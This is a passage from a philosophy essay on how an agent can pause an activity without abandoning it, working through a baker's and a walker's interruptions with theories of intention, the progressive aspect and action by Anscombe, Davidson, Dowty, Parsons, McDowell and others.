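# Persisting intentions and interrupted action: how an agent can stop an activity without abandoning it

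## What it is to interrupt an activity without giving it up

People often interrupt what they are doing. They stop cooking to answer the telephone, put a book down to feed a child or leave a letter half written overnight, and in most such cases neither they nor anyone around them would say they had given the activity up. It is harder to explain why they have not. A person who is away from the stove does nothing towards the meal, so something other than her present movements must explain why she has not given up cooking it. Philosophers of action have looked for the explanation in her intentions, her plans, her beliefs about what she is doing and the structure of actions themselves. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied related problems with other methods.

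### A baker and a walker

A baker starts a sponge cake at ten o'clock. By twenty past, she has beaten the eggs with the sugar and the flour is ready. Then the doorbell rings. She talks to a neighbour at the door for twelve minutes, then returns to the kitchen and folds the flour into the eggs. The cake goes into the oven at twenty to eleven, and at eleven she is washing up while it bakes. If the neighbour had asked at the door what she was doing, she would have answered that she was baking a cake, and it would have been odd for the neighbour to deny it.

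A man leaves home at two o'clock to walk to the railway station, which is thirty-five minutes away. After ten minutes he meets a friend and stops to talk for a quarter of an hour. He then sees a sale sign and leaves his route to look at a house, walking five minutes there and five back. He continues to the station and arrives at three.

The bell, the friend and the sign are interruptions, events that make an agent stop working on an activity before finishing it. A pause is a period when the agent does nothing towards the activity but has not given it up. The agent may still be active during a pause. The baker walks, opens a door and talks during hers, and the walker keeps walking throughout his detour, though it brings him no nearer to the station.

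His case also shows that whether someone can resume an activity may depend on how the activity is described. Walking as such has no endpoint. McDowell (2011) observes in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action* that as soon as one is walking, one has walked, whereas nobody has crossed a street before reaching the other side. Hornsby (2012) adds in *Actions and Activity* that a stretch of strolling is over simply when the strolling stops. If the walker had gone out merely to stroll, nothing about strolling would settle whether his quarter of an hour on the corner fell within one stroll or between two. But he was walking to the station, so part of the walk remained until he arrived, and after the talk he could do the rest of the same walk. Resumption in this sense means continuing the same activity from the point reached rather than starting a new one of the same kind, and it is clearest for activities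 that have an end to reach.

### Five ways the morning can go

Keep everything up to the bell fixed, and vary what comes after.

| Outcome | 10:20 to 10:32 | Her intention to bake this cake | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pauses and resumes | At the door, talking | She keeps it | She folds the flour into the eggs |
| She completes the cake without a pause | In the kitchen, ignoring the bell | She keeps it until the cake is done | The cake is in the oven early |
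| She abandons it | At the door, talking | She drops it on hearing that her guests cannot come | She washes the bowl |
| She forgets it | At the door, talking | She loses it without deciding anything | She goes into the garden and finds the eggs at noon |
| She starts a second cake | At the door, talking | She drops it, then decides to bake for the school fair | She breaks fresh eggs into a clean bowl |

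An agent abandons an activity by dropping the intention to do it, whether by decision or by change of mind. In a lapse, the agent loses the intention without deciding to, as the forgetful baker does.

A camera in the hall could record the same twelve minutes in four of the five outcomes. The exception is the baker who ignores the bell, because she never pauses. A baker with eggs waiting might hurry her neighbour along, but she doesn't have to, and a baker who has just given up on her cake may be just as brisk.

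What the baker does in the kitchen afterwards usually shows whether she resumed or started again, but not always. Suppose that the baker who gave up on her tea-time cake and decided to bake for the fair finds the beaten eggs still usable, and folds the flour into those. Her movements before, during and after the talk are now exactly those of the baker who resumed. The fact that one bowl of eggs became one cake doesn't seem enough to show that the two cases are the same. If she had given up and her son had finished the job, there would also be one cake, but nobody would call it a single person's uninterrupted project. If there is a real difference between resuming and starting again, it lies in what happened to her intention on the doorstep.

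### What it is to act intentionally

To do something intentionally is to do it on purpose. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) takes this to be the subject of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the source of much of the modern discussion. Anscombe identified intentional actions as those of which it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?", meaning for what reason. In her best-known example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man is moving his arms up and down because he is operating a pump, operating the pump because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is poisoning the people in the house. If he had no idea he was pumping water, he would still be pumping it, but not intentionally. An action can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. A baker beating eggs may also be waking the cat, but she does only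 the first on purpose.

When the baker is at the door, Anscombe's question "Why?" has two separate sets of answers. She is standing there because the bell rang, and she is baking because people are coming to tea. She can answer for both, which is some reason to say that she is intentionally doing both. Unlike beating the eggs, though, talking at the door is not a step towards making the cake.

The word "intention" has several uses. On Tuesday evening the baker intends to bake on Wednesday. This is an intention for the future, and she can have it without having done anything to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to review a book but has not yet opened it. When the baker begins on Wednesday at ten, she has an intention in action, which is one she is carrying out. (Buying the eggs on Tuesday was arguably only preparation,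 though the line between preparing and beginning is hard to draw.) The intention with which she acts is the further purpose that explains what she is doing at the moment, as when she beats eggs with the intention of baking a cake.

None of these clearly describes the baker's intention during the pause. It is not purely for the future, since she has already started. It is not obviously in action either, since she does nothing to carry it out for twelve minutes. Nor is it the intention with which she talks to her neighbour. McDowell's description at least fits her position. He says that an agent partway through an action intends to do whatever she still needs to do to finish. Having beaten the eggs, the baker intends to fold in the flour. That intention refers back to the work already done, which an intention to start a second cake from scratch would not.

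A person can get what he intended without having acted intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention gives the example of a man who intends to skip breakfast, then skips it because he forgets about it. Likewise, if someone intends at ten o'clock to bake a cake, a cake on the table at noon doesn't prove that the intention led to it.

### States that last while nobody is thinking of them

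Philosophers commonly treat beliefs and intentions as standing states, which an agent has even when not thinking of them. A sleeping doctor still believes that the heart pumps blood, and may still intend to visit Lisbon in June. Likewise, the baker can keep her intention while she listens to the neighbour describe a burst pipe and isn't thinking about eggs. If an intention were an episode of thought, hers would have ended when her attention moved, and a baker who pauses would be no different at that moment from one who forgets.

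McDowell's remarks on knowledge give one account of how such a state lasts. Someone who sees a traffic light change can express what she knows by saying "The light is turning green." A little later, she would have to say "It turned green a while ago." On McDowell's view, she has kept the same knowledge but must express it in different words. He thinks intentions persist in the same way, because the agent can keep track of the time and, once she has started, of how far she has got.

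Forgetting makes it hard to explain what having the intention amounts to during an interruption by appealing to what the baker would do. If she has only paused, she would mention the cake if the neighbour asked, look at the clock if the story grew long, and go back to the bowl when the neighbour leaves. But the baker who finds her eggs at noon may groan and start on them at once, and if the neighbour had asked her at twenty-five past ten what she was doing, she might well have remembered the cake. Perhaps she lost the intention and formed it again at noon, or perhaps she had it all along and failed to think of it in time. If we say she still has the intention whenever she would give the right answer when prompted, we will count many lapses as pauses, but if we require her to return without any prompt, we will count as lapses many pauses that end with a glance at the mixing bowl.

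### Why the causal theory leaves the pause unexplained

Probably the most widely held account of intentional action is the causal theory, which explains a bodily movement by the mental states that cause it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave it its modern form in 1963. Suppose that Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there; he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus can supply it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of his going. If in fact he went for the haircut, something must single that pair out as his reason, and Davidson argued that only causation can do so: wanting the haircut moved him and wanting the soda did not. Let B be a bodily movement and S1 to Sn the agent's mental states. In its simplest form the theory then holds that

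B is an intentional action if and only if S1, …, Sn cause B.

Early versions took the states to be beliefs and desires. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most later versions gave the central role to intentions, which guide and coordinate an action as well as start it.

The formula requires a movement, but none of the baker's movements between 10:20 and 10:32 is a movement towards the cake, so as far as baking goes there is no B for her mental states to cause. The theory does explain those movements well as the action of answering a door, since she wanted to know who was there and believed she could find out by opening it. Davidson's own examples make the difficulty easy to miss, because flicking a switch and buttering toast are short and usually uninterrupted, and he describes them once they are over. Tenenbaum, in *Precis of rational powers in action*, makes a related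 complaint about theories of rational choice, many of which start from instantaneous choices and treat the spread of action over time as an afterthought.

A defender of the causal theory can reply that there is nothing here to explain, because baking the cake consists only of the movements before the bell and after the talk, and the twelve minutes between them are no part of it. But then the baker speaks falsely when she tells her neighbour that she is baking. The reply also doesn't explain what joins the two sets of movements into one action. A desire for a cake and suitable beliefs are not enough, since both sets also come from these in the case of the reused eggs, where she gave up one project and began another. The defender could add that a single intention must have caused both sets, and may well be right. But that intention must then have survived for twelve minutes while causing no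 movement towards the cake, and the formula doesn't explain what that survival consists in.

The idea of guidance, which causal theorists developed for a different problem, gives them a richer resource. Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by this thought that he loosens his grip. A desire and a belief cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally. Harry Frankfurt concluded that what matters is the agent's control over a movement while it is happening, not what came before it. In his example, which Carter retells, a driver's car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver does nothing, but he is content with the car's course and ready to step in, so he is still guiding it. This account fits the baker at eleven o'clock, when the oven is doing the work and she would act if she smelt burning. It fits less well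 when she is at the door, because the eggs in the bowl are only losing air, whereas the coasting car is making progress. She is ready to return to the eggs and start moving again, but until she does there is no movement for her to guide.

Hornsby's objection to the causal theory is more general. She argues that the theory attends to finished events and so leaves out the agent, who is engaged in activity for as long as she is raising her arm or strolling through a town. Hornsby's account therefore focuses on action in progress, as the baker's case seems to require. But she also compares activity to a stuff, and says that strolling pervades the time it occupies as beer pervades a volume of space. Baking does not pervade the baker's hour in this way unless we already have grounds for counting the twelve minutes at the door as baking. None of this refutes the causal theory, which may still be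 able to account for long, interrupted actions once it says more about the states that cause them.

### Candidate answers, and the evidence for them

McDowell answers that the baker is still baking because one intention persists from the first egg to the finished cake. Michael Bratman, whose planning theory was a response to Davidson, would point to her plan, which settles what she is to do and which she does not reconsider without cause. Other philosophers look to the action itself. Tenenbaum holds, in The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action III*, that baking is a "gappy" action, one that contains stretches in which the agent does nothing for its sake. Russell (2020), in *Intention as action under development*, argues that an intention is not a mental state but an action at an early stage of its development. Another answer, drawing on Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, is that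 the baker is still baking because she knows, or at least believes, that she is. Some of these answers are compatible.

Several fields provide very different kinds of evidence about interrupted activities. Linguists study verb forms such as "is baking", which can apparently be true of a woman while she is standing at her front door. Philosophers argue from cases like hers. Psychologists interrupt people in the middle of tasks and record whether, and how quickly, they resume them. Computer scientists have written logics and programs that represent an intention as an explicit entry, so anyone can check during a pause whether it is still there, which nobody can do with the baker. Language-model agents, language models that run in a loop with tools and some form of memory, now carry out tasks with many steps and leave records that researchers can search for anything that functions as an intention.

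## What "is baking a cake" means while nobody is baking

When the baker tells her neighbour "I'm baking a cake", she uses the progressive, the English verb form that presents an action as under way, not completed. Linguists and philosophers of language have argued since the 1970s about what makes such sentences true. They have mostly discussed actions that are never completed because of something like a lightning strike or an oncoming bus, and have written much less about an agent who stops for twelve minutes and then carries on. Their theories still apply to the baker, and her case is a fair test of them because what she says at the door seems true.

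### Walking, walking to the station and going for a walk

*Progressive* (Zucchi 2021) traces McDowell's contrast between walking and crossing a street back to Aristotle. The philosopher Zeno Vendler later used the contrast as a test for verbs, which Parsons discusses in *The Progressive in English* (1989). By this test, walking is an activity, while crossing a street and baking a cake are actions with an end point.

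The test applies to descriptions, not movements. The man who stops on the corner at ten past two has walked but has not walked to the station, even though his walking and his walking to the station consisted of the same steps. Parsons found that this made verbs hard to classify, since running to the store seems to be a case of running, and some theorists had to treat a verb like "play" as ambiguous.

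"Going for a walk" is harder to classify. It resembles crossing a street in that someone can be doing it and never have done it. If rain drives a man back from his own gate, he was going for a walk, but he would hardly claim to have gone for one. But no particular place or distance completes a walk. After ten minutes someone has had a walk, and another ten only make it longer. Hornsby distinguishes strolling, an activity of which there can be more or less, from a stroll, a single event that can be counted, and adds that there are no strolls without strolling. A walk that someone goes for is a countable event, as a stroll is.

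A walk with no destination can also include ten minutes on a bench. A man who sat down partway through would probably say he took one walk that afternoon, but by Hornsby's rule that a stretch of strolling ends when the strolling stops, he took two. So an activity apparently doesn't need an end point to include a pause, provided that something makes it one whole. In a walk to the station, the destination does this. In a walk without one, it may be setting out and coming home, or whatever the man had in mind when he left.

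### The imperfective paradox

The central difficulty about the progressive is how "she was baking a cake" can be true if "she baked a cake" never becomes true. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox, though Zucchi points out that it is a puzzle and not a paradox in the logician's sense. Bar-Asher Siegal and Nadathur (2025), in *Processes, events & the imperfective paradox*, give it a metaphysical form. If baking a cake is a unified whole marked out by its completion, it is unclear how "baking a cake" can describe anything that happened when the cake was never finished. The same problem arises for the baker's morning at twenty-five past ten, because nobody yet knows whether there will be a cake.

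The logicians Dana Scott and Richard Montague proposed that a progressive sentence is true at a moment if its non-progressive counterpart is true at every moment of some interval around that moment. As Parsons shows, this wrongly implies that if Samantha is building a house now, she has already built one, because "Samantha builds a house" must have been true a little earlier.

Michael Bennett and Barbara Partee suggested in 1972 that "Mary is building a house" is true at a moment if that moment falls within a longer interval over which she builds a house. This accounts for the baker's pause. If the cake comes out of the oven soon after eleven, she baked it over an interval that began at ten, and the twelve minutes at the door fall inside that interval. But the proposal would also count her as baking during those minutes if she had given up on the doorstep and later used the same eggs in a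 cake for the school fair, since she would still have baked one cake over the longer interval. It also fails when nothing gets finished. Parsons objects that if lightning kills Mary with her house half complete, we say that she was building a house but not that she had built one.

### Dowty and the normal course of events

David Dowty, the linguist who gave the paradox its name in 1979, replaced the actual future with normal ones. He called a possible world an inertia world if it matches ours exactly up to the time in question and then develops in the way most compatible with what has happened so far. Applied to the baker, the rule that Zucchi reports comes to this:

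"She is baking a cake" is true at a time i if and only if some longer interval i′ contains i and continues after it, and she bakes a cake over i′ in every inertia world.

The real world need not be an inertia world, so a baker whom lightning strikes was still baking a cake.

The rule doesn't require any baking at i itself. In the normal course of events from 10:25, the neighbour finishes her story and the baker adds the flour to the eggs, so what the baker says at the door is true. If the baker has given up, she will normally wash the bowl, and if she has forgotten the cake, she will normally go into the garden, so in both cases the sentence is false. Dowty can therefore distinguish a pause from abandonment or a lapse without mentioning intentions.

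But he does so by forecasting, and what the baker will do does not always show what she is doing. The best-known counterexample, due to Frank Vlach, is a woman who was crossing the street when a bus hit her. Once the bus was bearing down on her, the normal course of events was a collision, yet she was still crossing. Suppose, similarly, that while the baker is at the door, water from the neighbour's burst pipe is already on its way through the wall and will ruin the eggs at 10:30. No normal continuation from 10:25 contains a cake, so under Dowty's rule she is not baking one, but afterwards we would say that she was baking a cake when the water came in.

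The forecast can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose she gives up at 10:24, on hearing that her guests can't come. At 10:28 the neighbour will mention the school fair, for which she never refuses to bake a cake, and she will use the eggs in the bowl. Throughout those four minutes, the normal course of events leads to a cake made from those eggs, so Dowty's rule apparently makes "she is baking a cake" true even though she has no intention of baking anything.

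Zucchi describes a repair by the linguist Fred Landman, who asks whether an event had a reasonable chance of continuing, judged only by what is internal to it. The bus is external to the crossing, so Landman can ignore it, and he could ignore the flood for the same reason. To tell a pause from abandonment, though, he would have to decide whether the baker's intention is internal to her baking. If it is internal, dropping it can end the baking's chance of continuing. If it is external, she still counts as baking after she has given up.

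### Parsons, Szabó and the bowl on the table

Parsons tried to do without possible futures. On his account, sentences about actions report events, and an event of baking a cake has a development portion, during which the baking is going on, and, if all goes well, a culmination, when the cake is finished. He writes Hold(e, t) for "event e is in development at time t" and Cul(e, t) for "event e culminates at time t". "She is baking a cake" then becomes

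∃e ∃x [baking(e) ∧ cake(x) ∧ Subject(e, she) ∧ Object(e, x) ∧ Hold(e, now)]

or, in words, there is a baking, with her as its subject and a cake as its object, which is in development now. For "she baked a cake", Parsons puts Cul(e, t), with t some past time, in place of Hold(e, now). The paradox disappears because an event can hold for a while and never culminate.

Parsons noticed the problem of pauses in passing. He remarks that when Mary is sitting still on a break, there sometimes seems to be little apart from her intent to distinguish her from a Mary who has given up building her house. He nevertheless kept intent out of his general analysis, because a river can be undercutting its bank and rivers intend nothing. He settled on the view that whether an event is in progress depends only on present activities. But nothing Mary is doing during her break bears on the house. If she is still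 building it, the event must hold throughout the break, and Parsons doesn't explain what makes it hold. His formula is also the same whether Mary will pick up her hammer again or lightning will strike her first. He can describe a final breakdown afterwards, as an event that held and never culminated, but nobody can use the missing culmination during the break to tell whether she has paused or stopped for good.

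The philosopher Zoltán Gendler Szabó objected to a different part of the formula, the clause cake(x), because it commits Parsons to there being a cake that the baker is baking even when she has only beaten eggs and sugar. Parsons accepted this commitment, noting that tourists say you can see the house Jack London was building when he died in a Northern California state park, although it is only a foundation and parts of some walls. Szabó replied that an incomplete house is no more a house than a fake diamond is a diamond. *The Progressive and Verbs of Creation* (Silk 2016) supports him with the example of a woman trying to beat a record of ten cakes in two hours. She has finished nine when a friend interrupts her during the tenth, and nobody would say that she has tied the record.

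Szabó's own proposal is that she was baking a "cake-in-progress", a material thing that need not be a cake. This may help with pauses, because the baker stops work at the bell but the bowl stays on the table. If her sentence is partly about what is in the bowl, at least one thing it describes lasts through the twelve minutes. However, the contents would also last if she had given up. Szabó could answer that they would then stop being a cake-in-progress and become leftover egg, but nothing in the bowl would have changed.

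Silk makes a similar point with two potters. Jane starts to shape her clay into a pot, Keith starts to shape his into a gargoyle, and both have to stop while their lumps are still exactly alike. Only their intentions can explain why Jane was making a pot and Keith was not. An account based on unfinished objects therefore seems to need the intention that Parsons left out. It also doesn't explain the walker's case, since he leaves no unfinished object behind when he stops to talk.

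### A broad and a narrow reading

Kevin Falvey argued more directly in *Knowledge in Intention* (2000) that a person may be doing something in a broad sense while, at that moment, she is doing nothing for its sake in a narrower sense. On the narrow reading, "she is baking a cake" means that she is working on it now, and on the broad reading it means that the project is under way. Tenenbaum relies on the broad reading to argue that actions can be gappy. Philosophers had already stressed that someone who is doing a thing may never succeed or get very far, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "openness" of the progressive. Falvey's distinction concerns what the person is doing at the moment rather than whether she will succeed.

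While she is at the door, she is baking a cake on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, so "She's baking a cake, but she's not baking at the moment" is not a contradiction. The distinction also helps with a dispute that Zucchi reports over a very similar case. Shannon is mixing the ingredients for a pumpkin pie, and her neighbour often pulls her away to play bridge. Douglas Wulf thinks one may say that Shannon is making a pie unless her neighbour pulls her away again, and he infers that if she is pulled away, she is not making a pie. Critics reply that "unless" does not support the inference. Whatever "unless" means, Wulf's conclusion is right on the narrow reading, since Shannon is not making a pie while she plays bridge, but on the broad reading she may still be making one.

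Suppose the baker makes the sponge layers on Friday evening and goes to bed, intending to fill and ice them in the morning. At three in the morning she is not baking in the narrow sense. Whether she is baking in the broad sense seems to depend on what someone asks. If they ask what she is doing, the right answer is that she is asleep, but if they ask why there are cake tins all over the kitchen, one can properly answer that she is baking a cake. By contrast, a woman who is having a wall put up this month is clearly still building a house at that hour, probably because a night is a small part of the time a house takes and a large part of the time a cake takes. Zucchi attributes to the linguist Paul Portner the view that the truth of a progressive sentence depends partly on the knowledge and interests of speaker and hearer. If that is right, the broad and narrow readings may be more like points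 on a scale than separate meanings, with context determining how long a break the activity can include.

Suppose she puts the layers in the freezer and goes abroad for a year, fully intending to ice them when she returns. Seven months later, few people would say that she is baking a cake, even though she still intends to finish it and could resume work on the same cake. If she had left half a novel in a drawer instead, they might well say that she was writing a novel. So a persisting intention and work that can be resumed are not always enough for the broad reading.

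Someone who says "She's baking us a cake when she gets back" is announcing a plan. Parsons warns against taking such uses as evidence, because "I'm making a cake" can answer a question about the morning's plans before anyone has bought the ingredients. But the border between announcing a plan and describing an activity is not sharp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe denied that "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" differ sharply when they answer the question why one is doing something else. In Silk's example, Faith is on her way to buy parts and explains her trip by saying "I am building a computer". Silk put the case to thirty-one native speakers, and nearly half agreed completely that what she said was true. Szabó would answer that Faith is only about to build one, and a small questionnaire won't settle the matter. But if Faith's remark is acceptable and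 the sentence about the frozen cake is not, speakers' judgements do not simply follow the agent's intention.

### Hornsby on what is going on during the action

Hornsby argues in *Basic Activity* that the idea of an action presupposes the idea of ongoing activity. If someone did a thing, then at some time she was doing it, and while she was doing it she was engaged in the activity of doing it. But the activity can occur without the action. If Ann sets out to run a mile and twists her ankle before finishing, she was for a while engaged in the activity of running a mile, but there was never an action of running one.

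The baker's case raises the question of whether her activity is still going on at 10:25. Hornsby says that Jones's buttering of his toast is present for as long as he is "actually busy" buttering it. A photograph taken at midnight can show it, and so can one taken a second later, unless he has stopped. A photograph of the baker at 10:19 shows her baking, but one at 10:25 shows her talking in a doorway. By this standard, the activity has stopped. But Hornsby also holds that a person is engaged in an activity at any time when she is doing it, and in the broad sense the baker is baking at 10:25. These two statements are consistent only if Hornsby means the narrow sense throughout, as she presumably does.

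It seems better to accept that the baker's action includes two stretches of activity with a gap between them. She may be doing something less visible at the door, such as keeping half an eye on the clock, but she may equally be absorbed in the story of the pipe. The core of Hornsby's argument allows for the gap, because it requires some activity for every action but not activity at every moment. Hornsby would, however, have to give up her stronger claim that an agent is engaged in activity for as long as her action is occurring.

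Hornsby comes close to allowing for gaps in another example, in which Clare runs a quarter of a mile before she decides to run a mile. Hornsby counts the whole mile as Clare's action if one grants that an agent need not be acting for the sake of her end the whole time. Still, this case differs from that of a baker who stops to talk to a neighbour, because Clare's first quarter-mile counted towards the mile, while the conversation doesn't help to make the cake.

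Two ordinary questions about time support the idea that an action can have a gap in it. Hornsby notes that "How long did it take you to do it?" is about the duration of an action, while "How long did you do it for?" is about the duration of a stretch of activity. The walker took an hour to walk to the station but spent only thirty-five minutes walking towards it. However, Hornsby's account gives us no way to say which stretches belong to the same action. She describes a stretch as ending whether someone interrupts the agent or the agent changes her mind, so the activity before 10:20 and after 10:32 can be the same whether the baker resumed one project or began another.

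### Rivers, falling trees and houses at the weekend

The progressive applies just as freely where nobody intends anything. A tree can be falling even if it lodges in a neighbouring tree and never reaches the ground. The progressive can also stay true through a pause without anyone's intention. In a dry August, a farmer can say that the river is undercutting its bank even though no water is touching it. A house can be going up on a Sunday, when the builders are at home, and can still be going up after one firm has gone bankrupt and another has taken over the site, though no single builder intended to see it through.

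So the broad reading cannot in general mean that someone has an intention, though it might still depend on an intention when the subject is a person. Naumann and Piñón's *Decomposing the progressive* includes the speaker's beliefs and the agent's ability and intention in its analysis. It requires the speaker to believe that the agent can carry out the whole action, but only for events that have an agent. Limiting the intention requirement in a similar way would deal with Parsons's river. But a speaker can be wrong about an agent. Thirty seconds after the baker has silently dropped her plan, the neighbour may say in good faith that she is baking a cake, assuming an intention she no longer has.

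The verb form also doesn't distinguish what a person does on purpose from what she does by accident, since "is waking the cat" has the same grammar as "is baking a cake". The ordinary use of "is baking" is good evidence against the argument that she must have stopped because her whisk is idle, since that argument assumes the narrow reading. But it is not evidence that her baking, in the broad sense, is intentional at 10:25.

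## One intention that lasts through the action

If the baker is intentionally baking at 10:25, the obvious explanation is her intention. She had it before the bell rang and acts on it again after the neighbour leaves, so it could connect the two periods of baking. But philosophers disagree about whether such an action involves one intention or many, and about whether an intention is a state of mind or only an aspect of what a person does. They have developed their answers mostly by considering a shorter action, crossing a street.

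### Three accounts of crossing a street

A woman stands on the kerb, intending to cross when the light turns green. The light changes and she walks to the other side. The American philosopher John Searle held that she has two kinds of intention. On the kerb she has a prior intention, whose object is the whole action of crossing. When she sees the green light, this intention starts to generate what Searle called intentions in action, whose objects are only the limb movements that crossing requires. As McDowell explains, Searle took the action to be a causal structure made up of these new intentions and the movements they cause.

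The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy objected that a person halfway across still has an intention about the future, because she intends to continue to the far side, not just to move a leg. Searle agreed, and replied that what remains of the prior intention shrinks as she advances but keeps generating intentions in action until she arrives.

O'Shaughnessy's own example was a swim from Dover to Calais, which Brozzo (2021) retells in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*. Someone decides on Monday to swim the Channel at six on Tuesday morning. The intention can't expire when he dives in, because without it he would have no motive to keep swimming and would join his friends in the boat. O'Shaughnessy concluded that an overarching intention to make the whole crossing lasts until the swimmer lands. He thought this intention also causes a continuous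 series of further intentions, one for each instant, to complete whatever part of the swim then remains. In this account, the swimmer also has intentions to move his arms and legs in the right way.

McDowell thinks one intention is enough. When the light changes, the woman's intention for the future becomes an intention in action, and its object remains the whole crossing even as she completes more of it. Someone who is halfway across and intends to cross the whole street already intends to cross the second half, so neither O'Shaughnessy's series of further intentions nor Searle's residue is needed.

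### How one intention changes

McDowell describes three ways such an intention changes shape, each depending on an ability. One is the change from an intention for the future to an intention in action, which requires the agent to keep track of time. The woman on the kerb only has to recognise a green light. The baker, who decided on Tuesday to start at ten on Wednesday, has to know on Wednesday that it is ten. If her clock has stopped, her intention may remain one for the future even after ten. She must also not have forgotten it or changed her mind, and nothing must prevent her from acting. A person who crosses a street on the spur of the moment skips this change, because her intention is in action from the start.

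As an action proceeds, more of it lies in the past, and the agent needs to keep track of her progress. McDowell says she cannot intelligibly intend to go on from where she is unless she knows how far she has come. When she crosses a street, the rest of the action is just more of the same. Baking a cake is more complicated because the next step depends on what she has already done. If she can't remember whether she added the sugar, she can still intend to finish the cake, but she can hardly decide on the next step until she has tasted the mixture.

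A pause can add to what an agent still has to do, which complicates McDowell's description of the part of the intention that concerns the future as diminishing. The walker who leaves his route has twenty-five minutes to go when he turns off and thirty when he reaches the house for sale. The baker's eggs lose air while she talks to her neighbour, and if the neighbour stays long enough, she will have to beat them again. So keeping track of progress during an interruption may take more than remembering the point reached. McDowell can allow for this, since what remains to be done can grow as well as shrink.

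The remaining change is in the agent's movements, and it depends on her being able to move her limbs as the action requires. O'Shaughnessy thinks each movement has a separate intention, whereas McDowell thinks a single intention takes a series of brief forms, as when the woman puts a foot down carefully on uneven ground. McDowell adds that competent walkers don't know exactly what their hips and knees are doing, so their movements are intentional only under a description such as "moving as walking requires". Similarly, the baker's intention takes the form of fast whisking at 10:15 and of slow folding after 10:32. While she is at the door, she makes no movement that baking requires, so her intention to bake has no bodily form.

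### Why there is no particular crossing to intend

The American philosophers Robert Brandom and George Wilson hold that an intention in action is distinctive because it can concern a particular action. On Tuesday the baker can only intend to do some baking or other the next day, but on Wednesday she can intend this very baking. Philosophers call an attitude toward a particular thing *de re*.

McDowell rejects the idea that an intention to cross the street is about a particular crossing, because the action may never be completed. If a bus knocks a woman down halfway, there is never a crossing for her intention to be about, yet she was crossing and intended to cross. A particular crossing exists only when she has crossed, and by then it is too late to intend it. Saying that her intention has a particular crossing as its object only if she reaches the other side doesn't solve the problem. "I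 am crossing the street" would then have a different logical form depending on whether she got across, and nobody could tell which form it had until the outcome was known. McDowell argues in the same way that "I am baking a cake" doesn't relate the speaker to a particular cake, even if she can later point to a finished cake as the one she was baking.

McDowell allows that an intention in action can relate to a particular activity. Walking is wholly present at any moment, so the woman can intend her present walking to contribute to getting her across. But the baker at the door isn't engaged in any activity that she could intend as a contribution to the cake.

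This makes resumption harder to explain, because we can't say that the baker intends one particular baking both before and after the talk. Her intention to finish refers back to the eggs she has beaten, but the baker who gave up on her tea-time cake can also refer back to the same eggs when she decides to use them for the school fair. McDowell would presumably say that the baker who gave up has had two intentions and the one who resumed has had only one.

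But he also warns against treating intentions as things that exist on their own. In his view, talk of an intention that persists and changes its shape is only a way of speaking about an action as it unfolds. It then seems that the intention is the same after the pause because the same action is still unfolding, and that the action is the same because the agent still has the same intention. This circularity matters little when a woman crosses a street without stopping, because each step follows the last, but it is a problem in the baker's case, where her intention was supposed to explain what links her work before and after the bell.

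### Still assenting, but not baking

McDowell also disagrees with O'Shaughnessy about how an intention relates to the action. O'Shaughnessy held what he called a dual aspect theory of bodily action, on which raising an arm is both wholly bodily and wholly psychological. "Willing" names the event's psychological aspect, not a cause that precedes it. He thought that all animals are capable of willing in this sense but that only some have intentions. A cat stalking a bird, for example, has an intention, since we explain its slinking by a future in which it has caught the bird. O'Shaughnessy therefore put intention outside the action, as something that starts and supervises it.

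McDowell says that in animals that can intend, willing takes the form of intention in action. So on his view, the intention is the acting itself, described in a way that brings out its psychological aspect. When a person concludes that she should cross now, assenting to that conclusion is beginning to cross, and she is continuing to cross as long as she does not revoke her assent.

The baker at the door has not revoked her intention, and she would tell the neighbour that she still means to bake the cake. By McDowell's account she should therefore be continuing to act, but she is standing at the door, doing nothing to make it. McDowell mentions an interrupted baker only to show that someone may have been baking a cake even though no cake resulted. He doesn't raise this difficulty, so the two replies below are inferences from his view.

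He could reply that she is acting in the broad sense, since the baking is under way while she talks. Continuing to assent would then still be continuing to act. But his theory was attractive because it treated a person's intention as an aspect of her bodily behaviour and not something hidden behind it, and her intention to bake is not an aspect of anything her body is doing at the door. He might say that it is an aspect of the whole morning's baking, which includes the talk as a piece of music includes a rest. But he himself argues that no such whole exists as a particular until the cake is finished, and at 10:25 it may never be finished. And if she counts as still baking only because she still assents, then calling her assent action adds nothing to saying that she assents.

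The other reply draws on McDowell's description of an intention for the future as "a potential action biding its time". When the bell rings, the baker's intention becomes one for the future again. The time to act on it comes when the neighbour leaves, which is as easy to recognise as a green light. On this reply she needn't be acting during the talk. But McDowell compares the change from future intention to action to a caterpillar's becoming a butterfly, and here the butterfly would have to become a caterpillar again. That may be a problem only with the image. A more serious problem is that the baker would not be intentionally baking at 10:25, so her remark to the neighbour would have to announce a plan. It is also unclear how short a wait could be. If she stopped for two seconds to push back her hair, her intention would apparently become one for the future and then an intention in action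 again, and this might happen dozens of times in a morning.

The appeal to the broad sense seems to raise fewer difficulties. McDowell could say that intention is an aspect of bodily movement only while the agent is at work, but he would then have to explain what it is an aspect of during pauses.

Searle and O'Shaughnessy have less trouble with the pause, because they keep the intention distinct from the movements. Searle's residue, or O'Shaughnessy's overarching intention, can last through the talk without producing any movements until the talk is over. O'Shaughnessy wrote, in a passage that Brozzo quotes, "Delete the intention at any point and the act fizzles out". The baker's case shows that she can also keep the intention and still stop working. But neither account gives a reason to say that she is baking while she is at the door, rather than intending to resume afterwards. Both philosophers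 would also have to explain why an intention that has been producing movements for twenty minutes stops producing them when the bell rings and starts again at the right moment.

### Explaining an action by a larger one

Michael Thompson, another American philosopher influenced by Anscombe, starts from the action in progress. If someone asks why the baker is beating eggs, we can answer that she intends to bake a cake or that she is baking one. Thompson calls the second explanation naive because it mentions no mental state. His naive action theory holds that such explanations are more basic than those that cite wants and intentions.

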